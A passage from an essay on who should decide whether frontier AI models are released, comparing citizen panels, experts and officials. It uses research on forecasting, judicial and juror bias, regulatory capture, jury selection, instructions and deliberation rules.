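The other condition, independence, is hard for any panel to meet. Suppose that everyone hears the same briefing, which is sound in three cases out of four. After a sound briefing each person is right 70% of the time, and after a misleading one only 30%. Each person is still right 60% of the time overall (0.75 × 0.7 + 0.25 × 0.3). But a majority of 11 is now right 92% of the time after a sound briefing and 8% after a misleading one, or

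0.75 × 0.92 + 0.25 × 0.08 ≈ 0.71

With 101 people the figure rises only to about 75%, because a large panel is almost always right after a sound briefing and almost always wrong after a misleading one. No panel of any size can do better than 75% in this example. If people just adopt the briefing's conclusion, and the briefing is right 60% of the time, 101 people are no more reliable than one.

In the tournament, the median forecast of the whole group was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the rule that extended the current trend. Averaging cancels errors only when some forecasts are too high and others too low, and on the hydrogen question both groups' forecasts were too low. The average of the experts' $3.50 and the superforecasters' $4.50 is $4.00, which is further from the actual $7.50 than the superforecasters' own forecast.

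A citizen panel that relied on one company's briefing would therefore gain little from having many members. It would do better to hear from evaluators who work separately and use different methods.

### Do diverse groups beat able ones?

In *Democratic Reason* (2012), the political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a large and varied group of ordinary people can make better decisions than a small group of the most able people. Able people with the same training tend to think alike and miss the same things. Nobody can know in advance whose knowledge a political question will require, so she favours choosing decision-makers by lottery to preserve the group's variety.

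Her argument draws on a theorem that Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004. Suppose the best possible solution to a problem is worth 10 points. The most able person reaches a solution worth 8 and cannot see how to improve it. Ten people who think the same way also get stuck at 8. A weaker problem-solver would stop at 6 alone but knows a trick that improves the 8-point solution to 10, so a group containing both of them reaches 10.

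The main objection comes from the mathematician Abigail Thompson, who argued in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem's assumptions contain its conclusion that a random group beats a group of the best problem solvers. Hong and Page assume that whenever a solution falls short of the best, somebody in the pool can improve it. They also make the random group large enough to include the people it needs, while their group of the best problem solvers consists in effect of copies of one person.

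The theorem also requires everyone to recognise a better solution when they see it. That requirement is reasonable for a puzzle, but people deciding whether to release a model to selected partners or hold it back disagree about which option is better.

Landemore's point is still plausible without the theorem. A hospital manager may know that her staff take months to install a software fix, and an AI evaluator estimating the danger of a hacking model could easily miss that. But this is a reason to add varied people to a group that includes experts, and little reason to replace the experts. The tournament did not test such a group, because its teams included experts and superforecasters but no ordinary citizens.

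### Forecasts that nobody can score yet

Expertise has improved the measurement of models, and experts have forecast the next two or three years better than an educated public has. Nobody has shown that expertise improves estimates of the risk of catastrophe. In the tournament, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with views about long-term risk, so it is little help in deciding whose long-term estimates to trust.

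Reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict others' forecasts. Superforecasters scored higher than experts, and participants with higher scores thought catastrophe less likely. But the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small community whose members have often discussed forecasting with one another, so the scores don't settle which group judges the risks better.

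Many more of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030, but if no AI catastrophe has happened by then, that will be almost no evidence about whether the AI experts or the superforecasters judged the risk better. The experts gave a 99.65% chance of no AI catastrophe by 2030, and the superforecasters gave 99.99%, so that outcome is only 1.003 times as likely on the superforecasters' forecast as on the experts' (0.9999 / 0.9965).

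Laypeople have extra difficulty with such small numbers. When the institute asked members of the public for the risk of extinction as odds instead of a percentage, their estimates fell about a millionfold. An employee of the institute thought the format would affect experts and superforecasters less, but had no measurement of how much less. The public's sensitivity to the format is one more reason not to ask a citizen panel for such a number.

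The experts' estimates also depend heavily on how fast AI improves. In the 2026 survey, the median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow until 2030 and 10% if it is rapid. All these figures cover every AI system built this century. An official deciding whether to approve a single model needs to know how much its release would add to the risk, and none of these surveys asked about that.

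People who disagree about the probability may still agree on what to do, if every estimate is above the level at which they would act. One skeptic in the 2023 project wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought that governments should respond to a 1% chance of most of humanity dying in the same way as to a 25% chance.

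## Are experts less biased than laypeople?

A bias is a tendency for something irrelevant to push decisions in a predictable direction. For example, someone can fully understand a safety test and still misjudge it because they own shares in the company or have just heard an alarming number. Training might protect experts from bias, but experts also have careers and employers in the field, which a randomly chosen layperson usually doesn't.

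Most of the experiments on professionals used judges. The law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and the magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich handed out short fictional cases at judges' conferences. They randomly assigned judges to different versions, so a large gap between the groups' rulings probably came from the detail that varied.

### Numbers that shouldn't matter

For one case in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (2005) asked judges how much a 31-year-old teacher should receive for his pain and suffering after a delivery truck hit him and he lost his right arm. Some judges learned what his lawyer had demanded in failed settlement talks. The materials reminded them that the rules of evidence forbid judges to use such a demand.

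| What the judges heard | Number of judges | Mean award | Median award |
|---|---|---|---|
| No figure (first comparison group) | 47 | $1,396,000 | $600,000 |
| Demand for $175,000 | 53 | $612,000 | $500,000 |
| No figure (second comparison group) | 37 | $808,000 | $700,000 |
| Demand for $10 million | 38 | $2,210,000 | $1,000,000 |

This is anchoring, which Viscusi used to explain mock jurors' penalties for carmakers. The means exaggerate the effect because a few huge awards can move a mean a long way. The two comparison groups read almost the same case, yet their means differed by $588,000. By the medians, the effect was still large even though the judges were supposed to ignore the demands. The low demand cut awards by 17%, and the high demand raised them by 43%.

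Laypeople do much the same. *Misjudging* (Guthrie, 2007) cites an experiment in which mock jurors awarded about $90,000 when the plaintiff's lawyer asked for $100,000, and nearly $300,000 when the lawyer asked for $500,000. The judges' and jurors' cases were too different to show which group is more susceptible.

Even obviously irrelevant numbers can anchor experts' judgments. Rachlinski and Wistrich (2017), in *Judging the Judiciary by the Numbers*, report that municipal judges fined a nightclub three times as much when it was named Club 11,866 as when it was named Club 58. In another of their experiments, judges reacted differently to the same probability depending on whether it was written as 0.1% or 1 in 1,000. Members of the public were similarly inconsistent about the odds of extinction.

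People who decide many cases also risk judging each one by comparison with the cases before it. Pennsylvania judges who had recently sentenced someone for a very serious crime gave sentences about 25% shorter for less serious crimes than judges who had not. An official who has just reviewed an unusually dangerous AI model might be more lenient with the next one. A citizen panel that meets once would avoid this problem, but it would also have nothing to compare the model with.

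### Gains, losses and hindsight

Framing means presenting the same choice as a gain or as a loss. Most people prefer a sure gain of $500 to an even chance of winning $1,000, but prefer an even chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $500. *Gains, Losses, and Judges* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2018) tested more than 1,000 judges in eight studies, each in a different area of law. In all eight, the frame changed the judges' decisions, though the facts and the money at stake were identical.

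Expertise may reduce bias a little. *Inside the Judicial Mind* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2001) tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five errors, including anchoring, framing and hindsight bias. All five affected the judges, though the judges seemed somewhat less susceptible than laypeople to two, including framing. In a field experiment, 93% of economics graduate students registered for an event on time when the fee difference was presented as a penalty for registering late, compared with 67% when it was presented as a discount for registering early. The framing did not influence economics professors, perhaps because they recognised the trick or because the money mattered less to them.

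Decisions about AI could depend on which option is framed as the starting point. In a Toronto survey, most residents refused to accept a rise in their yearly accident risk from 0.5% to 1% in return for $700 more income. Most also refused to give up $700 to lower the risk from 1% to 0.5%. So they preferred whichever combination of risk and income they already had. A panel might similarly tolerate a risk from a model that customers already use, but refuse to accept the same risk from a new one. Part of that difference would be reasonable, because withdrawing a model disrupts people who rely on it. To measure how much of it is due to framing, an organiser could ask half the panel the question one way and half the other.

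Hindsight affected judges about as strongly as it affected laypeople in the railroad experiment. Guthrie and his colleagues also found this effect when they described a prisoner's appeal to 165 judges, told each judge that it had ended in one of three ways, and asked which of the three had been most likely. Of the judges told that the appeal court had upheld the original decision, 81.5% said that upholding it had been the most likely outcome, compared with 27.8% of those told that the court had overturned it and 40.4% of those told that it had ordered a milder penalty.

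Judges did resist hindsight bias when they decided whether police had enough evidence to justify a search. They gave the same answers whether or not they knew that the search had found something. Rachlinski and Wistrich suggest that judges answer this question by applying earlier court decisions rather than estimating a probability. They also conclude from the wider research that experience and specialisation do not make judges less prone to mental shortcuts. If both conclusions are right, detailed rules protect decision-makers from bias more than experience does. Officials who review frontier models have few precedents to apply, because the field is new and the government keeps its framework secret.

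### Evidence that a judge must forget

Courts exclude some relevant evidence, such as private conversations between a client and a lawyer. In an experiment by Wistrich and colleagues, a consultant claimed that a film studio had promised him a producer's credit. Of the 45 judges who heard only the admissible evidence, 25 (56%) ruled for him. Other judges also heard a recording in which he admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for the credit. Of the 24 who ruled the recording inadmissible, only 7 (29%) decided in his favour.

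In a fictional sexual assault trial, 49% of judges convicted the defendant, but only 20% did when they also read a remark about the woman's sexual history, even though most of them ruled it inadmissible. Judges did ignore a confession that police had obtained after the suspect asked for a lawyer. In a later experiment on illegally obtained confessions, judges were more likely to rely on the confession when the crime was serious, and more likely to ignore it when the police had behaved especially badly.

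Stephan Landsman and Richard Rakos ran one of the few direct comparisons with jurors. Participants considered a case in which a man burned himself while pouring gasoline on a pile of leaves and blamed the maker of the can. Some also learned that the company had later sent customers a warning and a recall notice, evidence that a court had ruled inadmissible. Guthrie reports the results.

| Found the company liable | Without the recall notice | With the recall notice |
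|---|---|---|
| Judges | 0% | 25% |
| Jurors | 9% | 27% |

The recall notice moved the judges by 25 percentage points and the jurors by about 18, so professional training gave no visible protection.

Jurors have a different protection, because a judge can keep evidence from them. In a bench trial, the judge who decides the case has already seen any evidence she chose to exclude. Telling jurors to disregard something they have already heard works poorly. A training document from Stetson University (2025) quotes a review which found that inadmissible evidence still had a small but consistent effect on verdicts. Instructions worked less well when the judge gave no reason for them. An AI panel could similarly have a chair who screens out irrelevant material, such as a company's political donations, whereas a cabinet secretary who takes calls from company executives has nobody to do this.

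These rulings were hypothetical, like the judges' verdicts in the agreement studies. Rachlinski and Wistrich also warn that scholars go looking for judges' failings, which probably makes judges seem worse than they are.

### Politics and disputed risks

About three-quarters of Americans think that judges' political views influence their decisions. *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?* (Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 253 judges, 217 lawyers, 284 law students and 800 members of the public. Participants read two cases and decided whether someone had broken a law. The researchers wrote the cases to provoke political feelings irrelevant to the legal question.

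Kahan and colleagues asked judges, lawyers, law students and members of the public to decide two legal cases. In one, an officer had passed information to a family-counselling centre, which supported abortion rights in some versions of the case and opposed abortion in others. Among members of the public who favoured equality and individual freedom over hierarchy and community, 52% found a violation when the centre supported abortion rights and 60% did when it opposed abortion. The other case divided the public more sharply. Judges with opposing outlooks mostly agreed on both cases, and so did lawyers. Law students split along the same lines as the public, though less widely.

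Like the public, the same judges were divided over the risks of climate change and legalising marijuana. Kahan and colleagues conclude that legal training and experience protect people from political bias, but only while they are doing legal reasoning. Careful thinking in general doesn't seem to reduce this bias. Members of the public who are more inclined to reason deliberately are more divided about climate change and gun control, perhaps because they are better at defending the view their group already holds. Choosing only highly educated citizens for a panel could therefore make the problem worse.

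A deployment decision includes both kinds of question. Whether a test shows that a model can break into a bank's network is a technical question. AI evaluators may resist political bias on it, as judges do with statutes, though nobody has tested this. Whether society should accept the remaining risk is more like the dispute over climate change, and the study gives no reason to expect AI evaluators or lawyers in high office to be less political about that than anyone else.

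Court records suggest that judges are less neutral than they were in the experiment. Guthrie describes a study by C. K. Rowland and Robert Carp of 45,826 rulings by federal trial judges between 1933 and 1987. Democratic appointees ruled in the liberal direction 48% of the time, and Republican appointees 39%. In racial discrimination cases, the figures were 57% and 42%. The study covered only cases with a written opinion, and Kahan and colleagues object that such studies can't separate political bias from the moral judgments that some laws require of judges. Both findings could still be right if training settles most legal questions and politics matters more where the law is vague. The law on releasing frontier models is unusually vague, so politics could matter more there.

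### Who sits on the panel

Anyone who chooses decision-makers can influence the decision without persuading anybody. *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012) measured this using felony trials in Florida from 2000 to 2010. In each of nearly 800 trials, the court drew a pool of about 30 people at random, and the judge and lawyers reduced it to a jury of six. The economists compared the random pools because lawyers pick jurors to suit the case, which would have made a comparison of the final juries misleading (Marginal Revolution, 2014).

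Anwar and colleagues found that juries drawn from all-white jury pools convicted black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. The gap disappeared when the pool had at least one black member. Bayer said in Queen Mary University of London's *All-white juries in parts of the US convict black defendants more* (2012) that "the luck of the draw" has a lot to do with convictions.

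A lottery is fair because nobody can rig it, but a small one often leaves out minority groups. If a group makes up 5% of the population, the chance that a random draw of n people includes none of its members is 0.95ⁿ. That is 54% for 12 people, 21% for 30, and 0.6% for 100. Organisers of citizen panels usually reduce this risk by reserving places for different groups. They can only do that for traits they think of in advance, and for AI the relevant traits might include whether someone's job is at risk.

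When political parties choose the laypeople, party politics can affect decisions. In Sweden, parties nominate lay judges, who sit beside a professional judge. In a later study, Anwar and her colleagues examined the Gothenburg District Court, which assigns lay judges to cases effectively at random. The court convicted young defendants and those with distinctly Arabic names substantially more often when one of the lay judges came from the nationalist Sweden Democrats. When one of the lay judges came from the feminist Left Party, it convicted more often in cases with a female victim. These lay judges also moved colleagues from centrist parties closer to their own positions. Random assignment gave defendants the same chance of facing these judges, but the parties still influenced verdicts because they had decided who could be assigned.

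The choice of expert also matters. Rachlinski and Wistrich describe American immigration judges, some of whom grant asylum in a high percentage of cases while others almost never do. An applicant's fate can depend on which judge happens to get the case. Similarly, when one commerce secretary decides whether foreigners may use a model, the decision can depend on who holds the office.

### Employers, clients and future jobs

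Laypeople's clearest advantage over experts is that they are less likely to have financial ties to the industry. Such ties can contribute to capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. Capture doesn't require bribery. Officials rely on companies for information, meet company staff often and members of the public rarely, and may hope to work for those companies later. Each company also has a lot to gain from a favourable decision, while the harm may be spread over millions of people who never hear of the decision.

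AI oversight is especially vulnerable to industry capture because few people can evaluate a frontier model, and many of them work for a developer, used to work for one, or could earn far more by joining one. Outside evaluators still depend on developers for access to models. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it disclosed in its public report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report. This doesn't show that OpenAI changed the findings, but readers could not check whether it had. Evaluators may also worry that publishing something damaging would keep them from getting access to the next model.

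The accord six companies signed in September 2026 adds independent auditors. Their independence will depend on who picks and pays them, because an auditor the company can replace loses money by finding problems. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where factories had been hiring their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the random assignment contributed. Measuring smoke is also much easier than measuring what an AI model can do.

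Ties to government can distort judgment too. An evaluator who depends on federal contracts might hesitate to contradict an administration that wants a model released or blocked.

People who have worked at the companies sometimes object publicly. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a court brief opposing its plan to take control away from the non-profit that governed it. Such objections deserve some extra weight because people who criticise an employer usually take a risk, while employees who praise a model's safety do not. But all twelve had already left, and outsiders can't tell how many former colleagues agreed with them. Current employees may stay silent because they are satisfied or because they fear for their jobs.

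### Keeping experts without keeping their conflicts

The simplest safeguard is to exclude everyone with a financial tie, but this would also exclude much of the expertise. Suppose a company's own evaluators would find 90 of 100 serious flaws in its models and outsiders would find 60. The insiders would still report more flaws unless they hid more than a third of what they found. Nobody knows the real numbers, and a company might well hide the worst flaws first. Even so, replacing insiders with an independent panel doesn't help much if the panel can't find the flaws.

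Because expert witnesses have no vote, a court can hear from a toxicologist paid by a chemical company, as long as the jurors know about the payment. A panel could also hear from AI developers' staff if they had no vote and the panel knew who paid them.

Recusal, which means stepping aside from a case because of a possible bias, works less well when people decide for themselves whether to step aside. In the experiment with the film consultant, some judges wrote on the form that they would recuse themselves. But most people are poor at noticing their own weaknesses. When Guthrie and his colleagues asked 155 magistrate judges how often higher courts overturned their rulings compared with the other judges in the room, 88% placed themselves in the half overturned less often. It would be safer for someone else to decide, using a rule such as one that bars people from ruling on any company in which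 they recently held shares.

American law is stricter about bias in judges than in agency officials. A judge should withdraw if there is a reasonable appearance of bias. Wistrich and colleagues point out that courts will remove a federal agency decision-maker only on clear and convincing evidence of an "unalterably closed mind". That test comes from a case about writing regulations. Under it, an official with strong views about one AI company could still help write the rules that govern it.

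Disclosure is cheaper but weaker, because a published list of an evaluator's clients doesn't show which tests a client asked the evaluator to skip. Similarly, Exxon's name on a study doesn't show which studies the company chose not to fund.

Random selection makes it hard for a company to place friends on a panel or court its members years in advance. A public body could also select experts this way, by keeping a list of qualified evaluators and, for each model, randomly drawing a few with no ties to its developer. The list would be short, though, and many people on it might hope to work for that developer one day.

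Laypeople without ties are still open to persuasion. Courts worry that press coverage sways jurors, and Rachlinski and Wistrich cite evidence that it can sway judges too. A developer, a rival company or an activist group could advertise to the whole population before a panel met, and an extreme figure from any of them could act as an anchor, as the $10 million demand did for the judges. Organisers can keep members' names private until the panel has decided, but members may still be influenced by advertising they saw before it met. Officials are publicly known and face such campaigns for as long as they hold office.

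## How do courts guide and check lay judgment?

Judges and lawyers decide who may sit on a jury and what it hears, and a judge can sometimes throw out its verdict. Courts adopted most of these safeguards long before anyone tested them, and some work less well than judges tend to assume.

### Choosing the jurors

Most jury systems draw names at random from the local population, but they miss some people. Many American courts use only the voter register, many summonses go to old addresses, and most states bar people with felony records. Hans and colleagues cite research finding that people with such records did not disproportionately favour defendants, though states usually exclude them for fear that they would.

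A random draw can also select someone with a tie to the case, such as the defendant's cousin. American judges and lawyers therefore question the candidates in a stage called voir dire, and the judge removes anyone with such a tie or a fixed opinion. Each side may then strike a limited number of other candidates without giving a reason, called a peremptory challenge. Voir dire relies on people to know and admit their own biases, but some give the socially acceptable answer or say nothing in front of strangers. Trial courts in England, Canada and Australia do not use voir dire.

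Peremptory challenges can add bias. In death penalty cases, lawyers removed black candidates 2.5 times as often as white ones, although the Supreme Court forbids removals based on race. These removals could change verdicts, judging by the Florida trials, where the racial make-up of the jury pool affected convictions. England, Canada and the state of Arizona have abolished peremptory challenges, but researchers do not yet know whether their juries are fairer as a result.

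Lawyers who try to predict which prospective jurors will contribute to a deadlock may also have little evidence to guide them. In *Are Hung Juries A Problem?*, Hannaford-Agor, Hans and colleagues (2002) looked for predictors of deadlock in the 2000–2001 felony trials in Los Angeles, Phoenix, the Bronx and Washington. They found no clear link with the jury's mix of sexes, races, ages and incomes, or with jurors' trust in the police. Previous jury service was linked to deadlock, but only in Washington and the Bronx. Across the four courts, 54% of the people on hung juries had served before, compared with 38% on juries that reached a verdict.

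### Screening and testing the evidence

American judges must keep unreliable expert testimony from the jury, but in the experiments with planted flaws, they admitted flawed studies as readily as sound ones. Screening probably excludes disreputable methods more often than badly applied respectable ones.

The other side can then cross-examine the expert and call one of its own, which works best when it exposes a specific flaw. This depends on both sides having the resources and skill to do it, and in the asbestos trial the defence did not call an expert to reply.

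If jurors are still unsure, the burden of proof determines which side loses. In a criminal trial the prosecution loses, so jurors do not have to work out what happened. In *Judicial Perspectives on the Jury* (Azcarate, Bibas and colleagues, 2025), a discussion among American judges, Paul Friedman recalls a juror who asked him after a trial whether she had been wrong to acquit. He asked for her reasons, then told her she had just described a reasonable doubt.

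Jurors probably apply the rule less precisely than that story implies. In the 1970s survey, they put the civil and criminal standards at almost the same percentage. The burden of proof still matters a great deal in close cases. American law has no rule on whether a developer must show a frontier model is safe or an official must show it is dangerous.

### Notes and questions

Many judges used to forbid jurors to take notes because they feared that jurors would miss testimony or that the best note-taker would dominate the discussion. Heuer and Penrod (1988), in *Increasing Jurors' Participation In Trials*, tested these fears in 67 real trials in Wisconsin. The judges decided at random whether jurors could take notes and whether they could question witnesses. A second experiment covered 160 trials in 33 states.

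The fears proved wrong, since notes were accurate, did not distract jurors and did not give note-takers undue influence. But the promised benefits mostly failed to appear, since jurors who took notes remembered the trial no better. The Scottish Government's *Methods of conveying information to jurors* (2018) points out that the two experiments were poor tests of memory. The Wisconsin jurors could answer the questions at home, on average two days later and without their notes, and the jurors in the second experiment only rated their own memory. The researchers' own accounts also differ on whether notes made jurors more satisfied with the trial. The 1988 article reports that they did, while Heuer and Penrod's *Increasing Juror Participation in Trials Through Note Taking and Question Asking* (1996) says that they did not.

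Mock trials with proper memory tests suggest that taking notes helps jurors. In the largest, with 576 people, note-takers recalled more relevant facts even after the researchers had collected their notes, and the benefit was greater in juries of twelve than in juries of six. Two small experiments found that a notebook with a section for each witness helped more than blank paper. In another experiment, having their own notes helped mock juries reach the legally correct award, but having a full transcript did not, perhaps because it was too long to search.

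Jurors who are allowed to ask questions ask few. In 33 of the Wisconsin trials, they submitted 88 questions, fewer than three per trial. Lawyers objected to 15, and the judges upheld every objection. The answers eased jurors' doubts about testimony but did not uncover important new issues. In the Delaware experiment on the hairs in the sweatshirt, juries that could take notes and ask questions understood the DNA evidence no better than juries that could do neither. Shyness may partly explain why jurors ask so few questions. In a survey of 361 English jurors, 67% had wanted to ask something during the trial, but only half of those felt able to.

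### Explaining the law

In early America, juries often decided questions of law as well as fact. The Supreme Court ruled in 1895 that they had no right to decide the law, which made the judge's instructions essential. By then, appeal courts were ordering new trials when a judge misstated the law, so committees of judges and lawyers drafted standard instructions that would survive an appeal, whether or not jurors could easily understand them.

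Jurors do badly when researchers test them on these instructions. *The "Kettleful of Law" in Real Jury Deliberations* (Diamond, Murphy and Rose, 2012) lists results from earlier studies. People who paraphrased the essential terms were right 54% of the time, mock jurors in a death penalty case scored 47%, and real civil jurors in Wyoming scored 58%. In one survey, jurors who had been instructed on a point of law rarely knew more about it than jurors who had not. Jurors also tend to think they understood the instructions, so asking them whether they did is a poor check.

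Clearer instructions can help jurors understand the law much better. In a mock trial for attempted murder with a plea of insanity, jurors answered 51% of questions about the law correctly after the standard instructions, 66% after researchers had simplified them, and 80% after a second rewrite. But "simplified" instructions are sometimes still complex. One team's new death penalty instruction was a single sentence of 52 words, and it made no difference. The Scottish Government considers the evidence for plain language overwhelming. However, Palo Alto University's *Finding a Balance Between Simple and Complex is Key for Jury Instructions*, which summarises a 2017 article by three Australian psychologists, reports that the usual techniques do not always work and that understanding stays low even when they do.

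Judges can also give jurors written instructions. In an English experiment with 243 people called for jury service, the share who correctly answered two questions about self-defence rose from 31% to 48% when they had a written copy. Jurors also seem to understand the law better when judges explain it both before and after the evidence. In one mock murder trial, jurors who heard the law before the evidence were more likely to put off a decision, although some lawyers worry that early instruction makes jurors decide too soon.

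Jurors' understanding of the law looks better in real deliberations than in test scores. Researchers filmed 50 Arizona civil trials in which each juror had a written copy of the instructions, and 17% of what the jurors said concerned the law. On 46 of the 50 juries, someone read an instruction aloud. When one juror wondered whether an injured man had received sick pay, another interrupted to say that the judge had forbidden such speculation. About 79% of the jurors' references to the law were accurate. According to the ABA Journal, 16% contained a misunderstanding, and the judge or another juror corrected about half of these.

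In an earlier study of mock juries without written instructions, about half of the statements about the law were wrong, and other jurors corrected only 12% of the errors. The cases were different, so written instructions may not explain the whole gap between the studies. Deliberation is also an easier test than a questionnaire, because a juror who has misunderstood something can stay quiet and let a better-informed one speak. Diamond and colleagues conclude that many of the remaining errors came from how the instructions fitted together or from subjects they left out, and that legal jargon was not the main source.

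### Asking narrower questions

A general verdict is a single answer, such as "guilty" or "liable". In a special verdict, the jury answers written questions of fact, such as whether a company knew about a defect and whether the defect caused a fire, and the judge applies the law to the answers. In a less restrictive method, the "route to verdict", jurors work through a series of questions but still give a general verdict.

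Most of the research concerns routes to verdict. In an Australian experiment with 183 mock jurors, a written summary of the law helped jurors answer simple questions about it, but only a route to verdict helped them answer questions that required applying it. Another experiment, with 545 mock jurors, found no benefit from a route to verdict, and recordings showed that few of the juries had used it. Judges apparently need to tell jurors to work through the route and to base their spoken instructions on it.

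Dividing a decision into parts can also change the result. Suppose a company is liable only if it was careless and its conduct caused the injury, and three jurors decide by majority. Anna answers yes to both questions. Ben thinks the company was careless but did not cause the injury, and Carla thinks it caused the injury without being careless. If the judge asks the two questions separately, the jurors answer yes to each by two votes to one, and the company is liable. If the judge asks only whether the company is liable, Ben and Carla both say no, and the company wins. Requiring unanimous answers avoids this conflict, but many civil juries decide by majority.

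Jennifer Walker Elrod, a federal appeals judge, told Azcarate and colleagues that forms with twenty to forty pages of questions confuse jurors, who then give inconsistent answers. In the pollution trial that Lempert reviewed, even a single badly explained question confused jurors.

### How often discussion changes the result

Jurors usually take their first vote early. Hannaford-Agor and colleagues compared the first and last votes on the most serious charge in about 320 felony trials.

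| First vote | Last vote the same | Last vote different |
|---|---|---|
| Leaning towards acquittal | 87% | 13% |
| Evenly split | 20% | 80% |
| Leaning towards conviction | 89% | 11% |

The first majority therefore held in almost nine out of ten trials. Some of the majorities that did not hold may have become even splits, so complete reversals were probably rarer still. But discussion settled most of the evenly split juries, and almost a quarter of jurors reported changing their minds during it.

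When the researchers asked jurors what verdict they would have given alone, 54% of juries had at least one member who disagreed with the group's final vote. Some jurors may have misread the question, and 12% skipped it, but a unanimous verdict evidently does not mean that all twelve jurors would have chosen it on their own.

In *Should Juries Deliberate?*, the philosopher Brian Hedden argues that juries should stop deliberating. He points out that discussion destroys the independence that Condorcet's theorem requires. He cites research in which deliberation improved mock jurors' memory only slightly but made them more confident, whether or not they were right. He suggests that jurors could vote without talking, average their estimates of the probability of guilt, or exchange views under a more structured procedure.

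Other evidence favors discussion. The mock jurors told a sound rat study from a weak one only after they had talked. In *Can Online Juries Make Consistent, Repeatable Decisions?*, Hu, Whiting and Bernstein (2021) reconvened online juries under new pseudonyms, so that members did not know they had worked together before, and gave them similar cases. The juries were as consistent as individuals, while combining people's opinions without discussion made decisions less consistent. But part of the juries' consistency came from discussion strengthening the initial majority, and a jury can be consistently wrong. A reasonable compromise is to have jurors discuss the evidence before anyone votes. In the four courts, hung juries had voted earlier than the others, and Hans and colleagues report that juries that delay the vote tend to recall more facts.

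### Smaller juries and majority verdicts

The US Supreme Court allows criminal juries of six but not five. Besides being less representative, a small jury is more likely to leave a dissenter without an ally. This matters because people find it much harder to resist a group alone than with one supporter, as the psychologist Solomon Asch showed in the 1950s. Suppose that 20% of the public would doubt the prosecution's case. The chance that a jury of n people includes at least two doubters is

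1 − 0.8ⁿ − n × 0.2 × 0.8ⁿ⁻¹

or 73% for a jury of twelve and 34% for a jury of six.

The Scottish Government's *Scottish jury research* compared mock juries of 12 with mock juries of 15, the traditional Scottish size. Each of the 64 juries watched a film of either a rape trial or an assault trial. Jurors in the smaller juries were more likely to change their position, but the difference was statistically significant only in the assault trial.

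Half of these juries had to be unanimous, and the others needed only a simple majority. Under the unanimity rule, more jurors favoured acquittal by the end. Five of the six unanimity juries that began with a majority for conviction failed to reach a verdict, compared with one of the 25 that began with a majority for acquittal. Six juries are too few for a reliable rate, but the contrast suggests that jurors who favour acquittal hold out more stubbornly than those who favour conviction.

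Requiring unanimity also seems to make juries more careful. In experiments from the 1980s, mock juries that had to be unanimous deliberated longer and examined the evidence more thoroughly than those that needed only a large majority.

Requiring unanimity leads to more hung juries. In the four American courts, 13% of juries failed to agree on at least one charge. Of the 43 hung juries whose final vote the researchers knew, 18 had no more than two dissenters, so accepting verdicts of ten to two might have prevented about 42% of the deadlocks. This estimate assumes jurors would otherwise behave the same, but a majority with enough votes might stop listening to the dissenters. England has such a rule, but the judge can use it only after the jury has deliberated for more than two hours.

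Hedden thinks that unanimity protects defendants less than people suppose, because a hung jury leads to a retrial rather than an acquittal. He suggests that a larger jury with a slightly weaker rule, such as 23 votes out of 24, might be just as hard to convince. If jurors voted without discussion, the comparison would depend on the strength of the case. When each juror has an 80% chance of voting guilty, all 12 members of a standard jury would vote guilty 7% of the time, and at least 23 of 24 would do so 3% of the time. When each has a 95% chance, the figures are 54% and 66%. The larger jury would therefore convict less often on doubtful evidence and more often on strong evidence, as a court should want, but it would need twice as many jurors.

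### Overturning a verdict

An American judge can take a case away from the jury if no reasonable jury could decide for one side. After the verdict, the judge can set it aside for the same reason, or order a new trial if it goes clearly against the evidence. In criminal cases, the judge can use these powers only in the defendant's favour, because a jury's acquittal is final. Most other countries let the prosecution appeal as well.

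Judges seem to use the power sparingly. Elrod presided over more than 200 trials, with and without juries, in five years as a state judge, and remembers only one verdict that warranted a new trial. The jury had awarded nothing for the pain of a torn shoulder muscle, although all the evidence showed that such an injury hurts badly. The lawyers agreed on a sum, so she did not have to order the retrial. We cannot tell from one judge's memory whether juries seldom go badly wrong or judges are reluctant to interfere.

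Appeal courts mainly check whether the trial judge admitted evidence wrongly or misstated the law. They presume that jurors understood and followed their instructions, despite the test results, and they almost never learn how the jury reasoned. In 1987 the Supreme Court refused to consider a juror's account of other jurors drinking alcohol and taking drugs during a trial. Since 2017, courts have made an exception when a juror clearly relied on racial prejudice. An appeal is therefore a weak protection when a jury receives correct instructions but misunderstands sound evidence.

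### Should jurors give reasons?

American juries, like English ones, give no reasons for their verdicts, so nobody has to write an opinion after a jury trial. This is partly why Elrod and Friedman both prefer jury trials, but the losing side can find the lack of an explanation hard to accept.

In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a Belgian jury trial had been unfair. The jury had convicted Richard Taxquet of murdering the politician André Cools. The trial judge had asked the jury 32 questions about eight defendants. Only four of the questions concerned Taxquet, and they were so general that the answers did not tell him which evidence had persuaded the jurors.

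The court did not require jurors to explain their verdict, however. The defendant and the public must be able to understand it, but clear instructions from the judge, precise questions and a proper appeal can make that possible. Hans and colleagues note that the court accepted the general verdict used in England and America, because a conviction implies that the jury found every element of the crime as the judge described it. This reasoning works only if the jurors understood the judge's description.

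Some countries go further. Russian juries answer detailed questions. Spanish juries must explain their verdict, with help from a legally trained clerk. France has required reasons for verdicts since 2011. In 2016, Belgium added non-voting professional judges to its juries, which had been all-lay.

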